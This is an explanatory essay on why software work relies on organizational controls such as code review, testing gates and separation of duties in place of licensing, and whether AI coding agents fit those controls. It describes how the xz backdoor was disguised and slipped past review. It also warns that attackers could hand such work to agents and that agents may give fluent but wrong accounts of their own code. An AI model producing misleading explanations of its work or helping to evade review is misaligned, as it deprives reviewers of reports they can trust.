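# Organizational controls in place of licensing: how software work is assured, and whether AI agents fit

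## What a licence does, and why most software work needs none

An occupational licence is legal permission to practise. A public authority grants it to a named person after a test of competence and can take it away for misconduct. Doctors and the civil engineers who sign the plans for a bridge need one, but most people who write software do not. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*, 6.4% of Americans in computer and mathematical occupations held a licence in 2025, compared with 21.6% of all workers and 39.7% of people in professional occupations generally.

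Companies that make software still have to prevent, catch or correct errors, and they do it with organizational controls, which are rules or mechanisms that an organization applies to work regardless of who did it. The main ones are code review, testing gates, change management, separation of duties and blameless postmortems. A licence, by contrast, applies to the worker. This difference matters in practice now that companies give software tasks to agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. An agent holds no licence, but neither do most of the people it works beside, and its work can go through the same controls as theirs. Whether those controls are enough depends on what a licence does.

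### The functions of a licence

Engineering is the closest comparison, and Texas has a well-documented licensing system for it. The stated purposes of the *Texas Engineering Practice Act* are to protect public health, safety and welfare, to let the public identify who may practise, and to "fix responsibility" for engineering work.

Licensing screens candidates at the start. *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Knight and Leveson, 2002) describes the model law that the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) urges on US states. A candidate must earn an accredited four-year degree, pass an eight-hour examination on engineering fundamentals, gain four years of acceptable experience, pass a second examination on principles and practice, and obtain written recommendations from other licensed engineers. Successful candidates become Professional Engineers (PEs). Knight and Leveson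 complained that most states granted licences for life and that most required no further study. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors, which licenses engineers in that state, has run a compulsory continuing education program since 2005.

The licence also confines its holder to a scope of practice, though loosely. In most states the certificate reads "Professional Engineer" and names no branch. Engineers judge for themselves whether they are competent for a job, and the state can fine them or take the licence away if they judge wrongly. The NSPE's code of ethics forbids engineers to sign plans on subjects in which they lack competence, or plans not prepared under their direction and control.

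Personal liability comes with the signature. An engineer in Texas must put a seal bearing his or her name on plans for a project in the state, and public officials who enforce engineering law may accept only sealed plans. The people who did the drawing may well be unlicensed, because the Texas Legislature exempts an engineer's employees and subordinates as long as they do not have responsible charge of design or supervision. Knight and Leveson make the same point about construction, where any number of people may work on a design and only the one who authorizes it for submission needs to be a PE. So even a strict licensing system allows unlicensed people to produce a design, but it requires a licensed person to answer for the result.

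Under the NSPE code, an engineer whose client insists on plans that break engineering standards must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Formal Response to Request for Policy Advisory Opinion* (2024) made the limits of this duty fairly clear. The board was asked whether it could discipline an engineer at a public body who had safety concerns about the expansion of a water system but no power to stop it. It answered that an engineer who knowingly seals a dangerous design commits misconduct. One who did not seal the design must put the concerns to the parties in writing, and must report any misconduct to the authorities if a risk stays unresolved. An engineer who can prove having done so is not subject to discipline, even if the expansion goes ahead.

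Finally, a licence can be taken away. The Texas board can reprimand an engineer, or suspend or revoke the licence, for gross negligence, incompetency or misconduct. If the engineer's continued practice would be an imminent threat to the public, the board must suspend the licence immediately, and a preliminary hearing follows within 14 days. At least six board members must vote to reinstate a revoked licence. An engineer whose licence is suspended or revoked therefore cannot move to another firm and keep offering engineering services to the Texas public.

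### How software came to do without one

Texas set up its engineering board in 1937, after an explosion at the New London School killed nearly 300 students and teachers. It later became the first state to license software engineers as such. *What Do You Mean I Can't Call Myself a Software Engineer?* (Speed, 1999) gives a former executive director's account of the board's reasoning. The board recognized software engineering as a distinct discipline in June 1998. It worried that its restrictions on the word "engineer" could cause hardship for people who already had the job title "software engineer", and it wanted a quicker way to license them.

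The route to a licence was still narrow. There was no national examination in software engineering, so the board relied on experience. Applicants needed a suitable degree, at least 16 years of creditable engineering work (12 with an accredited engineering degree) and nine references, five of them from licensed engineers.

Texas asked the two main computing societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, to help write an examination, and the request divided them. White and Simons (2002), in *ACM's Position on the Licensing of Software Engineers*, recount that the ACM's council voted in May 1999 to oppose licensing as premature and unlikely to improve software quality. In June 2000 the ACM withdrew from the committee it shared with the IEEE Computer Society because the committee's work had drifted towards licensing. The council's deeper objection was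 that the public would take a licence as an assurance that the holder can produce reliable software, and the council thought the field knew too little to give that assurance.

The ACM had meanwhile set up a task force, under John Knight and Nancy Leveson, on safety-critical software, the kind whose failure can injure people. It concluded unanimously that PE licensing for engineers who work on such software would be neither practical nor effective. Several of its practical objections concerned the licensing exams of the time. The fundamentals exam covered chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which computer science students had little reason to study. After legal challenges over subjective marking, the examiners had kept only multiple-choice questions, and the task force doubted that these could test skill in safety-critical software. Updating an exam took about three years. Knight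 and Leveson also questioned who would need a licence. They listed requirements writers, coders, testers and project managers, and asked whether someone who uses a spreadsheet is practising software engineering.

A better examination could resolve some of that, but not the objections about the effect of licensing. A PE examination aims at minimal competence, and the task force saw little gain for safety-critical software from such a low standard. There was also no agreed body of knowledge to examine. Almost everyone who wrote such software worked for a company or a government and would be exempt from licensing anyway.

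The task force also thought licensing could do harm. Courts had consistently rejected malpractice suits against software engineers because software engineering was not a licensed profession. Licensing would remove that reason, and juries and insurers might then decide what good engineering practice is. The task force preferred a mix of other remedies, including government regulation, standards, better education, pressure from insurers, and independent inspection of the software itself.

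According to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), Texas closed the experience-only route in 2006, and a consortium of the Texas board, the NSPE and two IEEE bodies developed a PE examination in software. It was first offered in 2013, but few people took it. NCEES, the national council that runs the PE examinations, announced in 2018 that 81 candidates had taken it over five sittings, that 19 had registered for the April 2018 sitting, and that it would discontinue the examination after April 2019. In April 2017, the software examination had 15 first-time candidates, compared with 317 for chemical engineering.

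The low numbers show that few people had a reason to want a licence, not that a licence would have done software no good. Tim Miller, who directed examination services at NCEES, told the NSPE that it is hard to get people to take an examination if the state boards are not regulating the profession. According to IEEE-USA InSight, candidates also had to pass the fundamentals examination first, and many competent software engineers had the wrong background for it.

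### The industrial exemption

Two legal rules keep most American programmers outside the licensing system. One is the definition of engineering. Speed explains that in Texas, writing software for power systems or for electrical and mechanical devices counts as engineering practice, but writing a business or financial system generally does not, even when a lot of money depends on it.

The other reason most software work needs no licence is the industrial exemption, which covers most of the people whose work falls within the definition. The Texas legislature extended it to employees of private industry in 1965, after companies complained that the licence requirement was too restrictive. According to Speed, engineers are exempt if they practise only for their full-time employer, work only on the employer's own facilities or products, use no engineering title outside the company, and do not claim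 to be qualified to offer engineering services to anyone else. The legislature explicitly lists software among the manufactured products the exemption covers, but it lets the board require a licensed engineer's seal on certain products where public safety calls for it.

The section was still in force in the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Texas Engineering and Land Surveying Practice Acts and Rules* (2026). The NSPE, which wants such exemptions phased out, counts them in 53 US states and territories. The Texas wording covers the company's activities as well as those of its staff. A Texas software maker therefore would not seem to need a licensed engineer just because it hands part of its product to an AI agent, as it did not need one when an employee wrote the same code.

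### Where software work does need a licence

Canada is the main exception. In British Columbia, nobody may practise software engineering, or use the title, without registering, according to Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Software Engineering Applicants*. Software counts as an engineering work there if developing it required a systematic, disciplined and quantifiable approach and if a failure could reasonably be expected to harm life, health, property, economic interests, the public welfare or the environment. Read literally, this definition would cover a good deal of commercial software. But the regulator accepts that many developers probably do no software engineering, and it puts the number of engineers and trainees working in the discipline in the province at just over 700.

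The rules differ in other provinces. Engineers Canada, the national body of the provincial regulators, advised in 2023 that in most of the country unlicensed developers may work on safety-related systems only in a team where a licensed engineer takes responsibility for all the work, much as in a Texas design office. Quebec lets non-engineers do software engineering if they avoid activities reserved for engineers and do not use the title of engineer.

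Alberta has exempted only the job title "software engineer" from its licensing rules. Its regulator, APEGA, asked a court to stop two companies from using the title and lost in November 2023. An amendment exempting the title came into force that December, according to Mondaq's *Eye on Regulation*. The appeal court later dismissed APEGA's appeal as moot. People who practise engineering in the province's technology industry still need a licence, according to APEGA's *Notification of Changes to the Engineering and Geoscience Professions Act* (2023).

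### The life of one change

An example repair shows what happens in place of a licence. Suppose an online shop charges for delivery twice whenever a customer pays with a gift card. A developer takes a copy of the codebase, which is all of the shop's program text, then finds the faulty calculation and corrects it. The developer then submits a change, which is one proposed edit to the codebase. This is called a pull request on GitHub, where many organizations keep their code, and a diff at Meta.

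The change now has to pass one or more gates, which are conditions for merging or releasing it. Merging a change makes it part of the shared codebase (Meta calls this landing). The usual testing gate is a required check, an automated test run that must pass before the merge. One test might place an order with a gift card and check that the total is correct.

In code review, a colleague reads the change, asks for corrections and, once satisfied, approves it. The approval is a recorded statement, by an account other than the author's, that the change may be merged. Parts of the codebase, likely including payment code, may have a code owner, a person or team who must approve any change there. The approval requirement is based on separation of duties, the rule that no one person can both make a change and authorize it.

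Merged code still has to be released to customers. Change management covers who authorizes a release, how many customers get it first, and how to withdraw it. If the new version mistakenly stops charging customers for delivery, someone issues a revert, a later change that undoes the earlier one.

By then the shop has had a production incident, a failure in live software. The team writes a blameless postmortem, an analysis that looks for causes in the system without punishing individuals. The team might find that no test had covered gift cards.

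A coding agent can take the developer's place at the start of this sequence. GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request* (2026) describes how the company's agent, Copilot, does this. Copilot works in a cloud development environment, where it edits the code, runs the project's tests and its linter (a program that flags suspect or badly formed code), and then pushes the result to the pull request. The change then goes through review and merge in nearly the same way as any other.

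GitHub adds some rules of its own by default. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) compares Copilot's standing to that of an outside contributor to an open-source project. The project's automated workflows, which can include its required checks, may have access to passwords and other secrets, so they do not start on the agent's changes until a person presses a button. Since March 2026 administrators have been able to waive this step to save time. Copilot's pull requests start as drafts, according to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks*. The developer who gave the agent its task cannot supply the required approval, and so is in effect treated as an author.

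An ordinary contributor is an author whose changes go through the same controls as everyone else's, with no extra rules or exemptions. By this definition, an agent is not quite an ordinary contributor yet under GitHub's default settings.

AI systems have also begun to review changes. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes an option, off by default, that lets organizations count Copilot's approval towards the number of approvals a change needs.

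The controls perform some functions of a licence well and others barely. Review and tests do screen, but they screen each change anew. Code ownership defines areas of responsibility more precisely than a PE certificate does. A reviewer can refuse an unsafe change and a failing check will block it, but the employer sets these rules and can lift them. No reviewer has a licensed engineer's duty to go to the authorities. None of the controls makes an author personally liable or bars a careless one from the trade, so a developer dismissed by one employer may write software for another the next day. A postmortem resembles a licensing board's inquiry, but it deliberately stops short of judging the individual.

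| Function of a licence | Control that stands in for it |
|---|---|
| Screening at entry | Code review and testing gates, applied to each change |
| Defined scope of practice | Code owners' approval for their parts of the codebase |
| Personal liability | |
| Duty to refuse unsafe work | Separation of duties and change management, which let someone other than the author withhold authorization |
| Removal from practice | |

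## The argument for relying on controls, premise by premise

Few organizations spell out why they let unlicensed people write their software, but the practice makes sense if five premises hold:

1. Someone can inspect the work before it does harm.
2. The organization can reverse the work afterwards.
3. The verdict does not depend on who wrote the work.
4. The inspectors are competent, independent of the author and have enough time.
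5. The organization bears the cost of failure, and so has a reason to keep inspection strict.

If all five premises hold, the author needs no licence, because inspectors stop most bad work and the organization bears the harm from the rest until someone reverts it.

None of the premises refers to a human author, so if the argument works for an unlicensed employee, it should work for an agent too. This is the ordinary-contributor thesis, that an agent needs no licence if it faces the same controls as everyone else. The thesis depends on the premises, which hold better in some organizations than in others.

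### Counting what escapes

A simple formula shows how controls can substitute for licensing:

escaped defects = N × q × (1 − d)

Here N is the number of changes, q is the share of them that are defective, and d is the share of defective changes that the controls catch. Licensing lowers q by keeping out weak authors and giving the rest a license they could lose. Controls raise d. Raising d from 80% to 90% halves the number of defective changes that get through, as would a licensing system that halved q.

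The figures below are invented, but they show what happens when agents multiply the number of changes.

| Changes (N) | Defective share (q) | Caught share (d) | Escaped defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 80% | 20 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 80% | 200 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 60% | 400 |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 60% | 20 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 98% | 20 |

Ten times as many changes means ten times as many escapes, even if the controls work as well as before. If hurried reviewers then catch only 60% of defective changes, the number of escapes doubles. To get back to 20 escapes, the organization would have to cut the defective share to 0.5% at the original catch rate, or catch 98% of defective changes. An examination of minimal competence seems unlikely to reduce the defective share that much. The organization can also lower that share without a licence, for instance by choosing a better model or giving the agent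 smaller tasks.

The formula ignores severity, so a misplaced button and a leaked password each count as one defect. It also treats d as the same for every author, although a malicious author will choose faults that reviewers are likely to miss. Nor does it account for repeated mistakes. An agent may make the same mistake in hundreds of changes, and if reviewers tend to miss it, many defects will get through review together.

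### Inspecting and reversing the work

Software is unusually easy to inspect in advance. A reviewer can read a change and run it many times before a customer depends on it, whereas a surgeon cannot try out an incision on the patient. An organization can also require the inspection at the point where harm becomes possible. *Software Engineering at Google* (2017) describes an "experimental" section of the company's codebase where the normal review requirements did not apply. Code running in production had to be in the main section, where those requirements applied. An agent could work in a similar experimental area with little risk to anyone.

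But an agent with tools can make changes as well as propose them. If it has the password to a live database, it can delete the customer records before any reviewer can object. The ordinary-contributor thesis therefore applies only to work that must pass a check before it takes effect.

Reversal is the weaker protection because reverting a change restores the code but doesn't undo the effects it has already had. Horizon, the accounting system Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office, is an extreme case. Correcting the software could prevent new false shortfalls, but it could not undo convictions based on earlier ones. According to BCS (2025), the UK's professional body for computing, more than 900 subpostmasters, who run local post offices, were wrongfully prosecuted between 1999 and 2015 after Horizon falsely showed money missing.

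### Software organizations still vet people

In practice, software organizations judge authors as well as changes. Open-source projects reserve commit rights, the power to add changes directly to the codebase, for people they have come to trust. Code owners' authority also depends on who they are. According to *Software Engineering at Google*, Google's review tools suggested reviewers based partly on who owned the code and who had written it.

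Google also has something close to an internal licence, called "readability". Google's *Knowledge Sharing*, which describes the practice around 2019, says that every change needs approval from someone certified in the language the change is written in. Engineers earn the certificate by sending real changes to a central group of reviewers, who comment on structure, documentation, test coverage and use of the language. The reviewers comment less as the engineer improves, and eventually the engineer graduates.

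Certified authors implicitly give this approval to their own changes, so two identical changes can face different requirements depending on who submitted them, which contradicts the third premise. The exemption is narrow, though, because code review remains mandatory.

Google's internal studies found that certified authors' changes took less time to review and submit, even after controlling for factors such as tenure. Google lacked objective measures of code quality and relied on engineers' satisfaction with their own code, which was higher among certified engineers. Some engineers considered the program a bureaucratic hurdle. The program also needs more human reviewers as the company grows, and around 20% of engineers were taking part at any time as authors or reviewers. It was still running when *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) described the reviewers'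 work as potentially monotonous and time-consuming, with hundreds of changing best practices to master.

An agent could in principle earn such a certificate, because the certificate rests on a record of good changes. But certifying an author assumes that the same author will submit the next change. A supplier can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and the old model's record may be a poor guide to the new one. An organization would probably have to certify an agent again each time its model changed.

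### The xz backdoor

A record of good work can also mislead people about a human author. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the best-known case, in which someone calling themself Jia Tan contributed diligently for over two years to xz, a compression library used in many Linux systems, before hiding a backdoor in it.

Jia Tan's first patch, in October 2021, was harmless, as were the next several. The maintainer, Lasse Collin, ran xz as an unpaid hobby project and was struggling to keep up. In spring 2022 two other accounts, probably fake, began to complain about slow progress and press for a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do and that Jia Tan might take a bigger role. By the end of the year Jia Tan had commit access, and in March 2023 built their first release. The Intercept (2024) reported that, as a co-maintainer,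 Jia Tan could add code without anyone's approval.

In February 2024, Jia Tan added the backdoor's binary code to the codebase disguised as test files, which are common in a compression library and hard to read. The script that activated it appeared only in the release package. On affected systems, the backdoor reached OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely, and let anyone with a particular key run commands without logging in.

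In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) analysed 1,020 commits (recorded edits to the code) and 307 mailing list messages from the project. They found that the attacker did most of the maintenance in 2023, including work on translations and the build system. They also concluded that the attacker apparently did not use write access in the attack itself, relying instead on the maintainer's role in preparing releases. No control in the project caught the attack. Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found it when he investigated why remote logins were using too much processing power.

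A licensing board would have asked Jia Tan for proof of identity, a degree and references. That might have deterred an amateur, but someone prepared to spend over two years on the attack might have found a way around these checks. The controls had more obvious gaps. Collin had no time and no independent colleague to check a co-maintainer's work, and the package that users received differed from the code that anyone could inspect. Requiring a second person to approve every release, however long the author's record, would have helped. Building packages directly from the code open to inspection would also have helped, and Arch Linux switched to doing this for xz on the day Freund reported the problem.

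To reverse the damage, Debian went back to an older version. It also shut down its package building to rebuild the machines, in case the malicious code had spread to them.

The case is therefore weak evidence for licensing but fairly strong evidence against relaxing controls for an author with a good record. That applies to agents as well. Przymus and Durieux warn that automation could make such attacks simpler. The main effort in this attack was patient, useful maintenance, and an attacker could now hand much of that work to an agent.

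### Who pays, and who can refuse

The fifth premise holds reasonably well for an online shop that overcharges its customers, because it has to refund them and may lose their business. It failed badly at the Post Office, which falsely accused Lee Castleton of stealing £25,000. He lost his legal battle to clear his name and went bankrupt, according to BCS. An organization that can push the cost of a defect onto others has less reason to pay for careful inspection.

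The argument for licensing is strongest here. An employer may relax its own controls to meet a deadline, and a reviewer who objects may suffer for it. Engprax (2024), a software audit firm, says that 75% of British software engineers faced retaliation the last time they reported wrongdoing at work, based on a survey of 280. Fear of losing the licence strengthens a licensed engineer's duty to refuse unsafe work. Sarah Matin, a licensed engineer who manages water quality, told the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2025) that she always thinks about her licence when making decisions. She is only one engineer, and the society favours licensing, but it is plausible that the fear of losing a licence has this effect.

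Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, builds a full proposal on this argument. It would license the people who build commercial AI products, not the AI systems themselves. Sharma points out that a hospital cannot demand that a doctor see twice as many patients if that would mean malpractice. Similarly, Meta could not force its engineers to openly release a highly capable model if the profession had prohibited such releases. A federal board would set the standards and discipline engineers who broke them. Engineers would face malpractice claims, and their employers would probably pay for the insurance.

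Sharma takes the rule on responsibility from the 1981 collapse of a walkway at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. The primary engineer, who had verbally approved an unsafe design change, argued that each engineer answered only for their own part. The professional conduct committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers disagreed and held the engineer whose seal approved the final design responsible for all of it. Sharma wants whoever gives final approval to an AI product to answer for everything from the training data to the safety testing.

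If this rule applied to ordinary software, only the approver would need a licence, so an agent could still write the change. The rule conflicts with the ordinary-contributor thesis only if the thesis also covers approval.

Replacing developers with agents, even developers who are unlicensed, still removes people who might refuse to build something dangerous or tell a journalist about it. An agent may decline some requests, but the company can switch to one that accepts them. None of the five premises covers this loss, because they concern defects in the work, not whether anyone should do it at all.

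Critics of licensing say that it raises barriers to entry without improving quality. Sharma concedes that some licences are hard to defend, and notes that American cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Sharma also accepts that medical boards lack the resources to police doctors properly. Sharma therefore proposes a well-funded board with as many outsiders as practising engineers, and enforcement by a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission. The process could take years, and Sharma would exempt research labs and open-source communities, so the scheme would not have covered a volunteer project like xz.

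The NSPE takes a broader position in one respect. It says that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the standards of engineering licensure. "Deploy or oversee" could plausibly include someone who uses a coding agent to work on the control software of a water plant.

### Registration after Horizon

The Horizon scandal has prompted a campaign for registration in Britain too. UKAuthority reported in June 2024 that BCS, formerly the British Computer Society, wanted people in AI and other high-stakes technology roles to be on a public register and unethical ones to be "struck off", as doctors can be. BCS now goes further for the public sector and recommends making registration a condition of every technology role, including those filled by contractors.

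*Public want higher professional standards for government IT staff* (Markson, 2025) reports on a YouGov poll that BCS commissioned in the summer of 2025. Of the 2,202 respondents, 85% agreed that IT professionals working on systems that affect the public should have to join a register and follow an independent code of conduct. The poll shows that people want accountability, but it is hardly evidence that registration would prevent another Horizon. BCS's existing register remains optional, even for its own members.

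The main reply is the Horizon case itself. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who had helped to build Horizon, defended it as an expert witness, according to the BBC's *What we learned from IT expert at Post Office inquiry*. In *Witness Statement*, Jenkins (2012) said he was a member of the British Computer Society (BCS), a Chartered Engineer and a Chartered IT Professional. He concluded that he fully believed Horizon would accurately record all the data submitted to it. Engprax argues that such titles can sway juries. It reports that Jenkins resigned his BCS membership in 2024, about twelve years after he signed the statement, following a warning that he could face disciplinary action.

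Engprax sells software audits, so it has a commercial interest, but the witness statement supports its central point. An opinion piece on HackerNoon extends the criticism to the legal regulators. The prosecutions went ahead even though lawyers are licensed. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* (2026) reported the referral of the Post Office's former general counsel only in June 2026. Alastair Revell, BCS's president at the time, acknowledged that many other professions were implicated.

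Chartered status from BCS is voluntary, so losing it would not have barred Jenkins from working on Horizon. The scandal is therefore a poor test of compulsory licensing for software engineers. It does show that a credential protects nobody if its holder sees no reason to object, or if the body that awards it waits a decade to act. Jenkins also worked for the company whose system he was vouching for, so he was not independent, and registration would not have changed that.

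### Safety-critical software

Even for aircraft and medical devices, regulators mostly govern the development process and the product rather than license programmers. DO-178C, published in 2011, is the standard that American and European aviation authorities accept for airborne software. The developer assigns the software a level from A to E according to the worst effect a failure could have. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives, and level D has 26. Someone other than the author must verify 30 of the level A objectives. Tests at that level must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

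IEC 62304 is the international standard for medical device software. It divides software into three classes, broadly by how badly a failure could injure someone, and requires more design documentation and testing for the higher classes. Manufacturers must also manage risks, control versions and track reported problems for as long as they maintain the product.

Neither standard requires programmers to hold a licence, but IEC 62304 expects the manufacturer to run a quality management system, which normally includes checks that staff are competent. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) appoints individual engineers to approve technical data on its behalf. The government vets the person who approves the work more closely than the people who produce it, as it does in a Texas design office.

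Besides ordinary controls, these fields have an outsider who can ask for the evidence, which partly answers the complaint that organizations police themselves. *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* came from a task force that knew this approach well. Its members included an expert in the certification of aircraft software and a vice president of a company that makes implantable medical devices.

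DO-178C also has a rule, written for more conventional tools, that would apply to agents. If a tool replaces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output, the developer must formally qualify the tool, which means producing evidence that it works as intended. A coding agent would not need qualification if the team verified everything it wrote, but an agent that reviewed the code in place of a person would. The evidence would be hard to produce for a model that can give different answers to the same question.

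## Code review: what it catches and what it assumes about the author

Code reviewers ask the author what a line is for, check some colleagues' work more closely than others', and expect the author to do better next time, although in principle they judge only the change. These habits developed among people, and some of them make less sense when the author is an agent.

### From inspection meetings to pull requests

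Code review began as a formal meeting. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes the procedure IBM used, called inspection. A team normally had four people: the program's designer, the coder, a tester and a moderator, who preferably came from an unrelated project. They studied the material beforehand, along with checklists of common errors. At the meeting one of them, usually the coder, talked the others through the work, covering every branch of its logic at least once. When anyone noticed an error, the moderator recorded it and the team moved on, because the meeting was for finding errors, not fixing them. Sessions lasted no more than two hours, since most teams found fewer errors after that. If the corrections affected more than 5% of the material, the team inspected all of it again.

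Fagan gave figures for one program at the insurer Aetna, written by two programmers and 4,439 statements long. Inspections of the design and code found 82% of the errors discovered from development through the first six months of use. Testing found the rest, and users found none. The work took 46.5 programmer days, against an estimate of 62. This was a single small program, and the total leaves out any errors that nobody noticed.

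Inspection was labor-intensive. Fagan estimated that one full round took 90 to 100 person-hours for systems software. Open-source projects later reviewed changes by email instead, and large companies built their own review tools. Reviewers now open a page that highlights the added and deleted lines, and they write comments beside them.

Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, found that the process had become light at Google. They analysed about 9 million changes from January 2014 to July 2016. The median change altered 24 lines and had one reviewer, and the median review was over in less than four hours. Most changes drew no comments apart from the approval. Developers spent a median of 2.6 hours a week reviewing.

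The lighter review process dropped the part of the meeting that tested the author's understanding of the code. In Fagan's inspections, the coder usually had to talk colleagues through the program, which would have been hard without understanding it. A pull request's author has to show that understanding only if a reviewer asks.

### What review did for human authors

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) found that reviewers at Microsoft suggested improvements to working code more often than they pointed out defects. They watched and interviewed 17 developers, classified 570 review comments, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the main reason for review for 44% of the programmers, but only 14% of the comments were about defects, while 29% suggested improvements such as making the code easier to read. Most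 of the defect comments concerned small slips in logic, such as a forgotten case, and only five of the 570 comments concerned security.

Sadowski and colleagues got a similar result at Google. They asked 44 developers about the review of one recent change, and only two said that the comments had found a bug. Even that low rate would amount to roughly 900 bugs a day if it held for all of the 20,000 or so changes that Google's developers made each working day, but a sample of 44 is too small to support a reliable estimate.

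Neither study measured the share of defects that reviewers catch, which the formula in the previous section uses. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) came closer in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*. They took four releases of three open-source projects and counted the defects that developers fixed in each component in the six months after release. They then tested whether components with less review had more defects, after allowing for size, earlier defects and other known predictors.

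Coverage, the share of changes that were reviewed, had a statistically significant effect in two of the four releases. In one of them, version 5.0.0 of the application toolkit Qt, the model predicted at least one defect in a typical component once coverage fell below 60%. But full coverage did not rule out defects. Of the Qt 5.0.0 components that turned out to have defects, 87% had every change reviewed, close to the 90% for all components.

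How changes were reviewed was more consistently linked to defects. McIntosh and colleagues looked separately at components with full coverage, which left three releases with enough data. In all three, components had more defects if more of their changes went through without discussion. In Qt 5.0.0, they estimated five extra defects in components where the author alone had approved at least 84% of the changes. In Qt 5.1.0, approvals faster than 200 lines an hour also predicted defects. These are correlations, and a team that skips discussion may be careless in other ways. The study didn't count comments from automated test systems as discussion, so it cannot show whether an AI reviewer's comments would do as much good as a colleague's.

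According to Bacchelli and Bird, reviewers find so few serious defects because changes are hard to understand. Reviewers told them that this was the hardest part of the job, especially understanding the reason for a change. Of the programmers surveyed, 91% said that unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, usually deeper and more detailed. When the written description was not enough, reviewers often talked to the author in person.

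Review also spreads knowledge. The early Google employee who introduced it told Sadowski and colleagues that the main aim was to force developers to write code others could understand. A second aim was for more than one person to know each part of the codebase, so the knowledge would stay if someone left. At Microsoft, all but one interviewee mentioned learning as a reason for review, and one tester read other people's reviews to find out which parts of a product a new feature would touch.

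Code review is also meant to teach the author, and there is some evidence that it does. Google developers in their first year typically received more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues. Sadowski and colleagues suggest that reviewers have fewer questions as the author gets to know the codebase. Reviewers may also go easier on senior colleagues.

There is less evidence that review deters careless work. One Microsoft manager told Bacchelli and Bird that having to explain code to peers "drives a higher standard of coding", and that the process might matter more than the result. Other managers wanted to ensure that nobody could change the code secretly. The link that McIntosh and colleagues found between self-approval and defects is consistent with deterrence, but it would also appear if second readers simply caught more mistakes. None of these studies measured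 deterrence separately.

### What reviewers expect of the author

Reviewers usually assume that the author understands the change, can explain it, has read it before sending it out, and will learn from the comments. Human authors often don't meet these expectations. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, recalls a 2016 Microsoft study of 911 developers in which only 26% said they always wrote a detailed description of the code for review. So an agent should be compared with ordinary colleagues, some of whom send out changes with little explanation.

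An author needs to understand a change, not just know that the code runs. Whoever repairs the gift-card fault in the online shop should know why the shop charged twice, which other code calculates delivery, and whether the shop promised some customers a different rate. An agent can often work out the first two by reading and running the code, and may search a large codebase more thoroughly than a new employee would. The third may not be written down anywhere. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* warns that an agent doesn't know a team's past incidents, its edge cases or any operating limits that are not recorded with the code.

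Agents can also overlook what is in the codebase. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, examined 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source project written in Python, to see whether agents rewrote functions that the project already had. They used a model to turn each function into a vector, a list of numbers that comes out similar for code that does similar things. The redundancy score of a pull request is the closest match between any new function *f* and any existing function *g*:

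score = max over all *f* and *g* of cos(v(*f*), v(*g*))

Here v(*f*) is the vector for *f*, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Agents' pull requests scored 0.287 on average, compared with 0.153 for people's. In a larger set of 3,858 Python pull requests, the two groups hardly differed in the usual measures, such as lines added or code complexity.

A duplicate function does no harm when the team merges it, but it causes errors later if someone corrects one copy and misses the other. If an agent added a second function for delivery charges to the shop's code, the next price change might reach only some customers.

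The result comes from one project, and a pull request that adds more functions has more chances of a high score. Huang and colleagues also took their pull requests from AIDev, a public collection released in 2025, so its agents are older than current ones. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) tested a related prediction. If agents see less of a large codebase than people do, reviewers should have to point them to code outside the change more often as the codebase grows. Such comments were more common in larger codebases for both agents' and people's pull requests, and there was only weak evidence that the rise was steeper for agents.

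An agent can fluently explain any line it wrote, but a reviewer can't easily tell how far to rely on the explanation. A colleague who says she avoided a method because it failed last year is reporting a memory, whereas an agent may be generating a new account from the code, and that account can sound right even when the code is wrong.

Reviewers seem to be aware of this. For *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matching questions about pull requests written by people and pull requests written mainly by AI. To check difficult logic, 71% would ask a human author for clarification, but 50% would ask the person who had prompted the AI. For AI-written changes, 34% said a statement such as "I can explain and maintain this change" would be among the most useful things to have, twice as many as for human-written ones.

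A reviewer who can check an explanation doesn't have to trust it. GitHub recommends asking for a new test that fails on the old code. For the shop, the test would place an order with a gift card and fail because the old code charges for delivery twice. If the agent cannot write such a test, either the repair is incomplete or the agent has misdiagnosed the fault.

At Google, authors look through the highlighted changes and the results of automatic checks before they send code to a reviewer, so the reviewer is the second person to read it. A team can instruct an agent to go over its own work in much the same way, but the reviewer may still be the first person to read the code.

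It can be difficult to tell whether a developer has read the agent's change they are submitting. More than half of the comments on agents' work in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* concerned pull requests that a developer had opened under their own account. Presumably some of those developers had read every line and others had glanced at the summary. A team can reasonably require the person who gave the agent its task to read the change before requesting a review. Whether that person could also count as the independent reviewer is a question about separation of duties.

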